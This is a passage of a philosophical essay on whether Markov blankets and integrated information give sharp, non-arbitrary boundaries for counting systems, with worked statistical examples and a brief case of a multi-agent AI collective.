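# Markov blankets and maximal integration as sharp boundaries for unified systems

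## Why would counting systems need a sharp boundary?

Markov blankets and maximal integration are two proposed ways to tell where a system ends. Markov blankets belong to the free energy principle (FEP), neuroscientist Karl Friston's framework, which describes any persisting system as if it inferred the causes of what affects it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside, given the values of the blanket. Blankets can nest, so a cell, the organ around it and the whole animal might each have one. Maximal integration belongs to integrated information theory (IIT), in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible cause-effect power over itself. Conscious systems cannot nest in IIT, because its exclusion postulate says that among overlapping candidates, only the one with the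 most integrated information counts as conscious.

A rule for where a system ends is also a kind of answer to an older metaphysical question of when several things make up one further thing. Philosophers have found that question very hard, for reasons that bear directly on both rules.

### The composition question

Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness*, uses the example of a hammer. While the handle and the head lie apart, there seem to be two things. Once the head is firmly fixed to the handle, there seems to be a third, the hammer. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked what you must do to some things to get them to compose something. He named this the Special Composition Question and distinguished it from the question of what composition is. McQueen and Tsuchiya (2023), in *When do parts form wholes?*, call it the composition question.

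There are three kinds of answer to the question of when things make up a further thing. Nihilists say they never do, so only things without parts exist and there are no hammers. Universalists say that every collection of non-overlapping things does, so there is an object that consists of your nose and the Eiffel Tower. Restricted composition is the view that some collections make up a further thing and others do not. In a world with just two partless particles, nihilists count two things and universalists count three. Someone who holds the restricted view needs to know how the particles are arranged before answering.

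Common sense favours a middle view, on which only some collections of things compose something. Yet the two extremes have dominated the debate, as Korman and Carmichael (2016) report in *Composition*, partly because the restriction is hard to state. If things compose something only when they touch, then strictly speaking there are no water molecules, because the oxygen atom sits about 96 picometres from each hydrogen atom. If the parts must instead hold fast to one another, then two people whose hands become paralysed and lock together during a handshake form a new object, an example McQueen and Tsuchiya take from van Inwagen. Gravity also holds all massive objects together to some degree, which pushes this second rule towards universalism.

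If we require only that a system's parts be close enough together, we have to say how close. Any exact distance looks arbitrary, and a vague one leaves some cases with no definite answer.

### The vagueness argument

David Lewis turned that dilemma into a general argument in 1986, and Theodore Sider later elaborated it. This vagueness argument is that any intuitive restriction on composition would be vague, but composition cannot be vague.

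The argument starts by supposing that composition happens in some cases and not in others. One can then line up cases, with hardly any difference between neighbours, from one where the parts clearly don't compose anything to one where they clearly do. The moment-by-moment assembly of the hammer is such a series. Either there is a sharp cut-off between two neighbours in the series, or there is a stretch of borderline cases with no definite answer about whether the parts compose something.

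A sharp cut-off looks unbelievable. It is hard to see how the head being a fraction of a nanometre closer to the handle could explain why a hammer exists in one case but not in another.

Why not accept borderline cases, then? Nobody minds borderline cases of baldness. The trouble is that composition affects how many things there are. Imagine a world that contains only the handle, the head and whatever they compose. If it is indeterminate whether they compose anything, it is indeterminate whether that world contains two things or three. Now write out the claim that it contains exactly two:

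∃x∃y (Cx ∧ Cy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Cz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

Here "C" stands for "concrete", which means not a number, a set or any other abstract thing. The claim is that there is a concrete x and a concrete y, that they differ, and that every concrete thing is one or the other. It could lack a definite truth value only if something in it were vague. Lewis and Sider hold that a word is vague when its users have never settled on one of several exact meanings. "Bald", for example, could mean having at most 100,000 hairs or at most 99,999. But "and", "not" and "the same as" have no such rival meanings, and "there is" does not seem to have any either. If it had two different candidate meanings, one would leave out something that the other covered, and so would fail to cover everything, as "there is" must. So the claim is either true or false, with no borderline cases.

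With cut-offs and borderline cases both gone, only "always" and "never" remain.

Many philosophers resist this argument, and the dispute is still open. According to Castillo-Gamboa's *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness*, the most popular response is to accept that existence itself can be vague, as Korman does. Castillo-Gamboa thinks this response fails, and offers a revised argument from premises he thinks most defenders of vague existence should accept.

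Noonan (2025) raises a more technical objection in *A Flaw in Sider's Vagueness Argument for Perdurantism*. Suppose that all vagueness lies in language and that logical words are exact, as Sider assumed. Then if it is indeterminate whether two particles compose something, there must definitely be a third thing, and it is indeterminate whether the particles are parts of it. The count is therefore definitely three. Noonan concludes that Sider's version of the argument fails, though Lewis's survives if "part of" is an exact term. This is a good objection to the counting step, but it helps less if we want a sharp boundary, since it keeps the count exact only by leaving open what the third thing contains.

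Vagueness about which parts a thing has need not make the number of things vague. Korman describes a cat with a billion definite parts and one borderline part, such as a hair that is coming loose. The cat definitely exists, so we can still count a billion definite parts, one borderline part and one cat. The count can become vague when it is unclear whether there is any further thing at all, as with the half-assembled hammer. The same problem arises over time. In *Against Vague Existence*, Sider applies the series argument to objects that exist for exactly a given stretch of time, so a rule for counting systems also has to deal with when a system starts and stops.

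### Sharp without being arbitrary

Restricted composition would survive the argument if the cut-off were sharp and something explained why it falls where it does. Merricks (2005) argues in *Composition and Vagueness* that this is possible, starting with the example of baldness. Enough of the hormone DHT causes baldness, but a man's DHT level does not determine whether he is bald. If men were lined up by DHT level, a man with plenty of hair might well stand next to a bald one, and this would not be odd. Such a jump would be very odd if they were lined up by their hairs, because baldness depends directly on the hairs. So a gradual series is evidence against a sharp jump only if the feature in question depends on what changes gradually. Sider's argument assumes that composition depends on something that changes in small steps, and Merricks finds no defence of that assumption.

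Merricks asks the reader to imagine that every composite object whistles, that partless things never do, and that it is never vague whether something is whistling. Anyone listening as a hammer was assembled would hear the moment it came to exist. Real composites don't all whistle, but Merricks believes that each has causal powers that its parts lack even when they work together. If it were never vague whether something had such powers, they would also mark the moment when a composite came to exist.

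Korman describes a related way to avoid the problem. If consciousness has no borderline cases, and if conscious beings are the only composite objects, then composition starts exactly where consciousness starts. Both assumptions are contested, and a serious drawback of the second is that it implies there are no hammers, and therefore no cut-off in their assembly. One could also accept a cut-off that nothing explains, which Korman calls brute. That may be coherent, but it doesn't help anyone find the boundary of an actual system.

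These escapes don't provide a quantity that anyone could calculate. McQueen and Tsuchiya argue that causal irreducibility, the idea behind Merricks's proposal, can't settle the composition question until someone defines it more rigorously. A rule based on a maximum or on independence looks promising here. "Tall" is vague, and any exact cutoff for it would be arbitrary, but "tallest in the room" is exact without a cutoff. A maximum works the same way because it depends only on how the candidates compare. Two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, which either holds exactly or doesn't. Independence is therefore like being completely hairless, which has no borderline cases, unlike being bald. Zero is also a less arbitrary number of hairs than 99,999.

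Physics-based rules are meant to achieve the same combination. For example, *Bound States and the Special Composition Question* (McKenzie and Muller, 2016) proposes that objects compose something when they interact and share a bound state, meaning a state in which their total energy is below zero.

### Five tests for a boundary rule

Sharpness by itself is cheap. Calosi (2022), in *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question*, points out that "things compose something when they have negative charge" is a perfectly precise rule. It is also a silly one. A boundary rule worth having should pass five tests:

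1. It is defined for the case. The rule has to give an answer for the actual system in front of us, as well as for the tidy mathematical models in which its authors first stated it.
2. It has no borderline cases. For every collection the answer is yes or no, even if our instruments are too coarse to tell us which.
3. It rejects some collections. McKenzie and Muller turn down a rule based on quantum entanglement partly for this reason: two of the fundamental forces have infinite range, so strictly speaking everything interacts with everything else, and the rule collapses into universalism.
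4. It does not depend on the describer's choices. Two people who cut the same system into different units, or follow it in different time steps, should arrive at the same boundary.
5. It bounds the kind of thing the question is about. A rule that picks out every conscious being might still be no guide to which objects exist.

A rule can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Universalism has no borderline cases and requires no choices, but it excludes nothing. The rule "close enough to work together" does exclude many candidates, though it leaves many borderline cases.

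### Four agents and a shared file

Groups of interacting AI agents are a hard case for any such rule. An AI agent is typically a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a search or editing a file. Suppose a user asks for a survey of the research on some drug. A coordinator agent splits the job among three worker agents, and all four are copies of the same language model. They exchange messages and write their findings to a shared file, and the user receives a single answer. Workers may join or drop out as the job grows or shrinks. This is a small AI collective, a group of AI agents that exchange messages or share memory while they work on a task.

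The four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. If the shared file can also be a member, there are 26 groups, and if the user can be one too, there are 57. A universalist accepts every one of these groups as a further object, but anyone who counts only some of them as systems needs a rule for deciding which.

"System" is also too vague a word for what the rule should enclose. The question could be whether the collective exists as a fifth object in addition to the four agents. It could be whether there are four conscious subjects here, or one, or none, where a conscious subject is a being with experiences of its own. Or it could be whether the survey is the work of one agent or several, in the philosopher's sense of an agent as something that pursues goals by acting.

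Something can be a single object without having feelings or goals. A hammer, if hammers exist, is an example. McQueen and Tsuchiya propose integrated information as a restriction on composition but stay neutral on whether it is also a criterion for consciousness. Even if their view is read as making it one, some parts of a conscious system exist without being conscious themselves.

Korman and Carmichael suggest that "the Supreme Court" is a name for nine people, not for a single object. Justice Kagan is part of the Court and her arm is part of her, but her arm is not part of the Court. This is what we would expect if "part of the Court" only means "one of the nine". Yet the Court hands down rulings that no justice could hand down alone. If Korman and Carmichael are right, several people can act together without composing anything. Proving that the coordinator and its workers act as one would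 then not settle whether there is a fifth object or whether anything in the arrangement is conscious.

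## How does a Markov blanket divide a system from its surroundings?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for programs that reason under uncertainty. A blanket identifies which facts a program can ignore, which saves a lot of computation. Friston later used blankets to describe the boundary between an organism and its environment. Both uses rely on the same kind of statistical independence, but Friston also restricts which parts of a system can influence which others, and he applies the idea to systems that persist over time.

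### Pearl's definition

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is a variable. Each arrow runs from a parent node to a child node and shows that the child directly depends on the parent. No path along the arrows returns to the node where it started.

Pearl's *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014) uses a network of five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery.

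The Markov blanket of a node consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For rain, the blanket is the season (parent), the wet pavement (child) and the sprinkler (the child's other parent). Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) give the same answer for this graph in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*. Only slipperiness is outside the blanket, so if you already know the season, whether the sprinkler was on and whether the pavement is wet, you learn nothing more about rain from finding out that the pavement is slippery.

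| Variable | Parents | Children | Children's other parents | Outside the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season | none | rain, sprinkler | none | wet, slippery |
| Rain | season | wet | sprinkler | slippery |
| Sprinkler | season | wet | rain | slippery |
| Wet | rain, sprinkler | slippery | none | season |
| Slippery | wet | none | none | season, rain, sprinkler |

Rain's blanket includes the sprinkler, along with rain's parents and children, because the sprinkler can also wet the pavement. Suppose that in some season rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 1/2, independently of each other, and that the pavement gets wet if and only if at least one of them wets it. Three of the four equally likely combinations leave the pavement wet, and two of those three include rain, so a wet pavement raises the probability of rain to 2/3. If you then learn that the sprinkler was off, rain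 becomes certain. If it was on, the probability falls back to 1/2. The two independent causes become informative about each other once you know their common effect. If the blanket contained the wet pavement but not the sprinkler, the sprinkler would therefore still provide information about rain from outside the blanket.

A program estimating a variable can skip everything outside that variable's blanket. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues draw a network with 18 hidden variables in which one variable has a blanket of six. With the blanket, a standard method of estimating that variable needs only those six instead of averaging over all 17 others. The six variables don't have to be a physical boundary, which is why Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish this "Pearl blanket" from the "Friston blanket", a supposed boundary in the world.

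Every variable and every set of variables in a network has a Pearl blanket. Rain and the sprinkler together have the blanket {season, wet}. Even the odd pair of season and slipperiness has one, consisting of every other variable in the network. Used as a boundary rule, Pearl's definition would therefore, like universalism, exclude no collection. It defines what would screen off a collection we have already chosen, but Friston also needs a way to pick out the collection.

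### Friston's four kinds of state

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) starts from the premise that a thing must be distinguishable from everything else. Friston takes this to require that the thing have internal states that are statistically separable from external states. A state here is the value of any quantity that describes the system, such as a position, a concentration or a voltage. The blanket, which Friston divides into sensory and active states, separates the internal states from the external ones.

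For a bacterium, the external states are those of the surrounding fluid, and the internal states are those of the chemistry inside the cell. The membrane supplies the sensory states. The active states belong to the protein filaments just beneath the membrane. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, writes the condition as:

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) p(η | s, a)

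The internal states are μ, the external states η, the sensory states s and the active states a. The bar means "given", and p is a probability, or a probability density when the states vary continuously. The left side is the probability that an internal and an external state occur together when the blanket is in a particular state. The right side multiplies the separate probabilities of each, as for two unconnected coins. The equation has to hold for every state of the blanket. An equivalent condition is p(η | s, a, μ) = p(η | s, a). Someone who already knew the exact state of the cell's surface could not improve a guess about the fluid outside by looking into the cell.

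The inside and the outside are still related. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) point out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that if the two were unconditionally independent, they would be two separate systems. The bacterium and the fluid around it affect each other a great deal, but only through the bacterium's surface.

The simplest version that Friston and colleagues give of the partition restricts which states can directly affect which others:

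| States | Directly affected by | Not directly affected by |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active | internal |
| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal | external |
| Internal (μ) | sensory, active, internal | external |

Influence can therefore travel in a loop. The fluid affects the membrane, which affects the chemistry inside, which moves the filaments, which push on the fluid.

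Pearl's rule about parents and children came from networks without such loops, as *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) explains, so we cannot just apply it to the arrows of influence here. In *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021), Da Costa, Friston and colleagues give an example in which the inside and the outside act on each other directly, with equal and opposite strength, yet are statistically independent given the blanket. They add that two states that do not act on each other are conditionally independent in some cases but not in all. To get from the table to the equation, Friston and colleagues need extra conditions, mainly on the part of the system's motion that circulates without settling down.

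### Which probabilities?

The equation describes a probability distribution over a system's states, and this distribution generally changes with time. Friston and colleagues see this as a problem, because if being a thing depends on a feature of the distribution, the thing might exist for only a vanishingly short time. They therefore use a steady-state density, a distribution that stays the same over the period in question.

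The system itself keeps moving at steady state. In a sealed container of gas, the molecules never stop, but the probability of finding them in any given arrangement doesn't change. Living things are assumed to be at a nonequilibrium steady state, where the system also keeps circulating through its possible states, as when a cell repeats the same cycle of reactions.

Assuming a steady-state density is demanding because the density covers the surroundings as well as the thing. In Pearson's simulated chemical mixture, where spots grow and divide, the density is a function of about two million variables, since it has to describe the concentrations of two chemicals at every point of a grid. The assumption also involves a timescale, because a cell that grows, divides and eventually dies can at best be at steady state for part of its life, and anyone making the assumption has to specify which part.

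Friston and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require a steady state and applies to whole histories rather than states at a single moment. If internal and external states never directly affect each other, and the random disturbances on each are independent, then the internal and external histories are independent given the blanket's history and the initial state of the whole system. This version requires knowing the blanket's entire history, while the steady-state version requires only its present state.

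### A room, a wall and a street

The condition is easiest to see with three variables that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Let μ be the temperature in a room, b the temperature of its outer wall and η the temperature of the street, each measured as a departure from its average. The wall is the whole blanket, so we don't need to divide it into sensory and active states yet.

For Gaussian variables, Da Costa and colleagues show that there is a blanket exactly when certain entries of the precision matrix are zero. The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the table that records how strongly each pair of variables varies together. A zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent once we know all the others. Suppose that its rows, in the order room, wall, street, are:

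(2, −1, 0)
(−1, 2, −1)
(0, −1, 2)

Inverting this gives the covariances:

(3/4, 1/2, 1/4)
(1/2, 1, 1/2)
(1/4, 1/2, 3/4)

The room and street temperatures have a covariance of 1/4 and a correlation of 1/3. The room tends to be warm when the street is warm, so someone with only these two thermometers could use either reading to help predict the other.

Once we know the state of the wall, b, the covariance between the room and the street falls to zero. To calculate this, we take their covariance of 1/4 and subtract the part that runs through the wall, which is the room–wall covariance times the wall–street covariance, divided by the variance of the wall: 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2)/1 = 0. The wall is therefore a Markov blanket between the room and the street.

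If a small crack in the wall links the room directly to the street, the two zeros in the matrix become −ε, where ε is a small positive number. The partial correlation between room and street, which is their correlation once we know the wall's temperature, is then ε/2. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.05, and with ε = 0.001 it is 0.0005. Another measure of the leak is conditional mutual information, which is how much we can still learn about one variable from another when we already know a third. It is about ε²/8, so it shrinks faster than the partial correlation as ε gets smaller.

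We can close the crack as gradually as we like. The leak gets smaller at each step, but while any crack remains, you can learn something about the room from the street that you can't learn from the wall. So there is no blanket until ε is exactly zero, and at zero there definitely is one. Lewis and Sider used this kind of series against restricted composition, but here the series has a sharp cut-off, and there is a reason for where it falls.

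The drawback is that this rule treats all draughty rooms alike. A room with ε = 0.000001 has no blanket, and neither does one with ε = 0.5, although nobody could distinguish the first from a sealed room with a thermometer. Relaxing the rule to allow small leaks would bring back the choice between an arbitrary cut-off and a vague one. How much this matters depends on whether the leak is ever exactly zero in real systems, which has to be tested by experiment.

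### From the blanket to inference

The description so far is purely statistical. Friston also claims that the states inside a blanket can be interpreted as inferring what is happening outside it.

This first requires a link between averages. For each wall temperature, the room and the street each have an average temperature. In the example both averages are b/2, so when the wall is 2 degrees above its usual temperature, the room and the street are each 1 degree above theirs on average. We can therefore work out the average state of the street from the average state of the room. Da Costa and colleagues call the function from the room's average to the street's a synchronisation map.

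A map from the average internal state to the average external state does not always exist. It exists only if any two blanket states that go with the same average internal state also go with the same average external state. For example, if a device's surface registers both temperature and humidity but its interior responds only to temperature, a dry day and a humid day at the same temperature would leave the interior in the same average state, so the interior could not represent the humidity outside. For Gaussian systems with randomly chosen links, Da Costa and colleagues show that the map exists with probability 1 if there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables, which roughly means that the interior has enough capacity to represent what the surface registers.

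We can use the map to assign each internal state a "belief" about the outside, meaning a probability distribution over external states. In the example, the belief for a room temperature of μ is a bell curve over the street's temperature, centred on μ with a variance of 1/2. The correct distribution given the wall's temperature, b, is a bell curve centred on b/2 with the same variance. The two distributions are the same exactly when the room is at its average temperature for that wall temperature.

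This is where free energy comes in. It has nothing to do with heat. It is a quantity from statistics:

F(b, μ) = D[q_μ(η) ‖ p(η | b)] − log p(b, μ)

In this formula, q_μ(η) is the belief we assigned to the internal state, and p(η | b) is the correct distribution given the blanket. D measures how far apart they are. It is never negative and is zero only when they match. In the example, it equals (μ − b/2)². The other term is the surprisal of the wall and room temperatures, which is larger when they are less probable. For any fixed wall temperature, both terms are smallest at μ = b/2, so the average room temperature is also the one with the lowest free energy.

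Variational inference approximates a distribution that is too hard to compute by adjusting a simpler one until its free energy is as low as possible. The average internal state is exactly the one this method would reach. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the blanket is split into sensory and active states, the average active state also minimises free energy, given the sensory states. They compare this to a controller that keeps a quantity near its target, as the body does with its temperature.

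A room does not calculate anything about the weather. Da Costa and colleagues write that internal states "appear to infer" external ones, and Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, calls the free energy principle an "as-if" formulation that describes physical motion in the language of inference. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics and accept that, as mathematics, it cannot be falsified by evidence. Evidence can still show that a model of a particular organism is wrong.

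The example is also symmetrical, since we can infer the room's temperature from the street's exactly as well as the street's from the room's. Friston's restrictions on influence have the same symmetry. If we swap the internal states with the external ones and the active with the sensory, the table of permitted influences stays the same. A blanket therefore separates two sides, but the independence condition doesn't determine which is the system and which is its environment.

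Pearson lists three requirements for the inferential reading: a steady state, a Markov blanket that holds in that state, and a synchronisation map. Something could therefore have a Markov blanket without its inside tracking its outside.

### To be a thing is to have a blanket

Friston's claim about existence is weaker than his claim about inference. He half jokingly describes his project as a theory of every "thing", and holds that anything that exists must have states that a blanket separates from the rest of the world. Friston and colleagues make this a definition, in which something exists, in the sense of being distinguishable from everything else, if and only if the paths of its internal states are independent of the paths outside, given the blanket. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The Markov blankets of life* that a cell ceases to exist if its blanket deteriorates,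 because nothing then distinguishes it from its surroundings.

There is a good case for taking this definition seriously as an answer to the composition question. Unlike closeness, independence needs no threshold. The definition also explains why the boundary falls where it does: once the blanket's state is known, further information about the inside doesn't help predict the outside. And because the definition includes persistence, it helps determine when a thing begins and ends, which a rule about spatial arrangement would not.

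The definition of a Markov blanket doesn't depend on what a system is made of. A membrane can be a blanket, and so can the sense organs and muscles around a nervous system. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a living system's blanket need not coincide with its skin and may include parts of the local environment. It would be hard to include those parts under a rule that required a system's parts to stick together. Blankets can also nest inside one another, so the same definition applies at every scale.

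A system also doesn't have to be alive to fit the definition. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the container around a gas as one example, and Possati treats the surface of a cup as the blanket between what is inside it and the hand or air outside. This is an advantage if we want to know which objects there are, because a rule for objects should cover cups. If the rule began with organisms, we would have to explain why they are special.

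The broad reach of Markov blankets is less of an advantage if we want to know where an agent or a mind ends. Kirchhoff and colleagues note that their account applies to coupled pendulums, which few people would call autonomous. They therefore also require an autonomous system to be able to change how it senses and acts on its environment. So even on their account, a Markov blanket alone is not enough to mark the boundary of an autonomous agent.

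Consciousness raises a further difficulty, because systems that are very different inside can have the same blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket over time. Two objects with different internal structures but the same boundary statistics interact with their environment in exactly the same way, so they count as the same type. On that definition, a conscious system and an unconscious one that exchanged the same signals with the world would be the same type of object.

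## Do nested blankets single out one boundary?

Markov blankets nest, so a person has one, and her liver and every cell in it have their own. This suits a rule for identifying objects, since most people already count both livers and people as objects. It is more of a problem for deciding where a mind ends or how many conscious subjects there are, because a list of boundaries at different scales doesn't show which of them enclose a conscious subject.

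### How small blankets make a large one

Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, organs form organisms, and organisms form social groups and ecosystems. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that each of these systems has its own blanket, made up of the blankets of smaller systems. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes how several blankets could become one. One of its conditions is that the agents affect one another only through their blankets. The outward-facing parts of those blankets then form the collective blanket. In a tissue, for example, the surfaces where two cells touch would not be part of the collective blanket.

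Kirchhoff and colleagues give a collection its own blanket only if the behaviour of the whole feeds back on the parts, as when the slow changes of an organ constrain the faster changes of its cells. Cells that merely lie together would not qualify.

A longer version of the room and street example shows nesting. Suppose the temperatures of a room, its inner wall, a stairwell, the building's outer wall and the street form a chain in which each directly affects only its neighbours. Once we know the inner wall's temperature, the temperatures further out give no more information about the room's, so the inner wall is a blanket around the room. In the same way, the stairwell is a blanket around the room and inner wall, and the outer wall is a blanket around everything inside it. All three are exact blankets, so being a blanket doesn't determine whether the system is the flat or the building.

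### Sixteen cells that expect a blanket

Could such a hierarchy assemble itself? Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, simulated 16 cells, each of which already had its own blanket. A cell could become one of three types, named after the states in Friston's partition, and each type secreted a different chemical signal. All the cells had the same prior beliefs, which here means built-in expectations about the signals a cell of each type would receive:

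| Type of cell | Expects signals from |
|---|---|
| Internal | internal and active cells |
| Active | internal, active and sensory cells |
| Sensory | active and sensory cells |

In the same "as if" sense as before, each cell compared the signals it received with the ones it expected, and reduced the mismatch by revising its estimate of its own type, changing what it secreted, and moving. The cells had no instructions about where to go or how many of each type there should be, but they settled into layers, with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it, and sensory cells on the outside.

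They then simulated 16 groups of 16 cells. Every cell now had the same expectations about its group's role among the groups as about its own role within the group. To save computation, they modelled the cells of only one group and assumed the other 15 behaved like it on average. The cells settled into their roles within the group quickly and converged on the group's role more slowly. The groups formed a larger blanket, in which the fully simulated group became an active group.

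This is a proof of principle that blankets can form out of blankets. However, the cells' expectations included the pattern of a blanket from the start, and Palacios and colleagues say that not every collection that minimises free energy will organise itself this way. The arrangement survived small random changes in the cells' starting positions, but changing how fast the signals faded or how easily the cells moved could change the number of internal cells. If the cells started too far from the final arrangement, a boundary might not form.

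More importantly for the composition question, the experimenters decided in advance which cells belonged to which of the 16 groups, and the second simulation determined only the cells' roles. It therefore can't show when several cells make up a further thing. The signals also fade exponentially with distance and never quite reach zero, so the cell in the middle still has a tiny direct effect on the outermost ones, like the draught through the crack in the wall.

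Palacios and colleagues conclude that no level is privileged, because each is large-scale compared with the level below and small-scale compared with the level above. They also accept that a blanket at one scale presupposes a stable setting at a larger scale, which leads to an infinite regress. So we can't single out one boundary by choosing the top level.

### One boundary around the mind

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks that one boundary matters more than the others. In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), he assumes that everything the brain does serves to reduce the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it gets. He argues that such a brain is "self-evidencing", meaning that it gains evidence for its own model of the world by explaining its sensory input. Similarly, if you see a footprint in the snow outside your window, the hypothesis that someone walked past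 explains the footprint, and the footprint is evidence for that hypothesis.

This requires a line between the evidence and the hidden causes that the brain infers from it. Hohwy puts the line at the sensory receptors on the input side and, on the output side, mainly in the spinal cord, where the predictions that produce movement arrive. The rest of the body is then outside the mind, along with the external world. Hohwy's book *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026) keeps to this view, describing the mind as active but blanketed behind the sense organs.

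Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein reply in *The Markov Blanketed Mind* that blankets occur at many scales, so Hohwy needs a reason to choose the one around the brain. They accept his premise that a mind is something that keeps prediction error low over the long run, but they think the whole embodied agent does this, sometimes together with things around it. A spider senses and catches flies through its web, so they draw the blanket around the spider and the web. Otto, a character from an earlier paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, relies on a notebook for his beliefs. His predictions would keep failing without it, so Kirchhoff and Kiverstein put the notebook inside his blanket too.

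Both sides need more than statistical independence to draw their boundary. Hohwy adds a claim about where the inference takes place, and Kirchhoff and Kiverstein add one about what the inference needs to succeed. The second claim is hard to limit. The water boatman is an insect that breathes underwater from air bubbles trapped by the hairs on its abdomen. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not minimise free energy without them. By that reasoning, a diver's air tank is part of the diver's blanket, and it isn't obvious why the compressor that fills the tank should be left out.

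Clark thinks the boundary is neither unique nor fixed. His best example, which Kirchhoff and colleagues take up, is the caterpillar. Inside the chrysalis, most of its body breaks down into undifferentiated cells, from which a butterfly forms. Clark identifies the agent with the whole life cycle rather than any one of these bodies. The caterpillar and the butterfly have different blankets, so they count as different systems if each stage is considered separately. Clark instead counts them as a single system that replaces its own boundary. Anyone using blankets to count systems therefore has to choose a period of time first.

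Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, go further and say that no boundary of a cognitive system is privileged. When a person gets cold, for example, her skin cells respond, her hairs rise, her nervous system makes her shiver, and she may put on clothes that her culture provides. They argue that the relevant boundary depends on the phenomenon and on what the researcher wants to explain, but that each boundary results from the system's own dynamics.

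On this view, all the boundaries are real, and there is no further fact about which one is the boundary of the mind. That is a coherent answer to which systems exist, but it gives up on finding a single boundary. Using explanatory interests to pick one would make the result depend on the describer. Ramstead and colleagues do say that the nested systems share one total free energy, the sum of the free energies at every scale, but we have to know what belongs to the whole before we can calculate that sum.

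### Could anything break the tie?

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston asked whether a given system has a unique Markov blanket. He answered that a system can have many, and that the universe probably contains an uncountable number. *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) holds that essentially all physical systems have blankets, so having one doesn't distinguish a system from others.

Friston tentatively suggested that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, where entropy measures how widely the blanket's states spread over time. An organism's surface changes slowly compared with what is on either side of it. If it kept rearranging itself, parts of the inside and the outside would come into direct contact and the blanket would be gone. He also saw that low entropy isn't enough to distinguish living things, because a petrified stone has low entropy too. Living things also move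 around, while returning to a limited range of states.

This was a conjecture about what makes some blankets lifelike, and it works less well as a way to choose exactly one. In the building example, if we extend the earlier precision matrix to five temperatures, both walls have a variance of 4/3 and the stairwell has a variance of 3/2. For a bell curve, lower variance means lower entropy, so choosing the blanket with the lowest entropy rules out the stairwell but leaves the two walls tied.

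That tie comes from the symmetry of the example, and almost any difference between the walls would break it. A more serious problem is that the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. If we measured only the outer wall in Fahrenheit, its variance would be 3.24 times as large and the inner wall would have the lower entropy. We can avoid this by using the same unit for both walls, but the voltage across a cell's membrane and the position of an animal's limbs have no common unit. If we group the states into discrete bins instead, the result depends on how fine the bins are. Adding a variable to a blanket can then never lower its entropy, so the rule also tends to select blankets with few variables.

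Slowness doesn't select a single boundary either. A cell's membrane can change slowly compared with the chemistry on either side of it, and so can the skin of the animal that contains the cell. Which of the two changes more slowly may depend on whether we watch for a minute or a month.

Friston used a different method to find the "principal" blanket in a simulation of 128 interacting subsystems. He recorded which subsystems were linked and ranked them by how strongly each belonged to the most interconnected cluster. He then defined the top eight as the inside and worked out their blanket. The links determine the ranking but not the cutoff of eight, and a cutoff of nine would have given a different inside. The links also depend on a time window. Friston counted two subsystems as linked if they had interacted at least once in the last 256 seconds of the run, and a longer window could only have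 added links.

One could also choose the system with the largest goals. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) call the scale of the largest goal a system can pursue, roughly, its "cognitive light cone". A single cell regulates its own chemistry, while a group of cells in an axolotl can regrow a whole limb. They use the idea to compare systems, not to choose between nested ones, and it would work poorly for that. People organised in societies can control events much further away than a person acting alone, so the largest goals might well belong to the society. There may also be no largest light cone, because a goal can be large in one respect and small in another. Pezzulo and Levin's example is the honey bee, which may navigate over long distances while planning only a short time ahead.

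López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, would identify the living system before drawing any blankets. In their theory of agency, a living system produces and repairs the structures that keep it going, which they call organisational closure. Blankets then describe how the system's processes depend on one another. A metabolic loop may have one blanket and sensing and response another, and some of these will partly overlap. They say that not every such blanket has to be real. To judge whether one matters, they ask whether the process it surrounds really senses and controls anything, and whether that process helps to maintain the processes that maintain it.

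This is a better reason for choosing a boundary than low entropy, since it explains why an organism is a unit and a candle is not. But it doesn't leave exactly one boundary, because a cell in an animal maintains itself and so does the animal. López-Díaz and Gershenson also treat agency as a matter of degree, so a multicellular collective can be weakly autonomous as a whole. Counting is even harder when two blankets partly overlap, because neither system contains the other and we can't pick the outermost, as we could with nested blankets.

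### Composition as compression

In *Constraining the Compression*, the philosopher Majid Beni (2024) uses the free energy principle to answer the composition question directly. Beni starts from a rule that Alexander Bird proposed in 2023 to defend the old idea that things compose something when they are fastened together. If the head of a hammer is firmly attached to the handle, we no longer need to describe the movements of each separately. A description of how the hammer moves covers both, perhaps with a small loss of detail.

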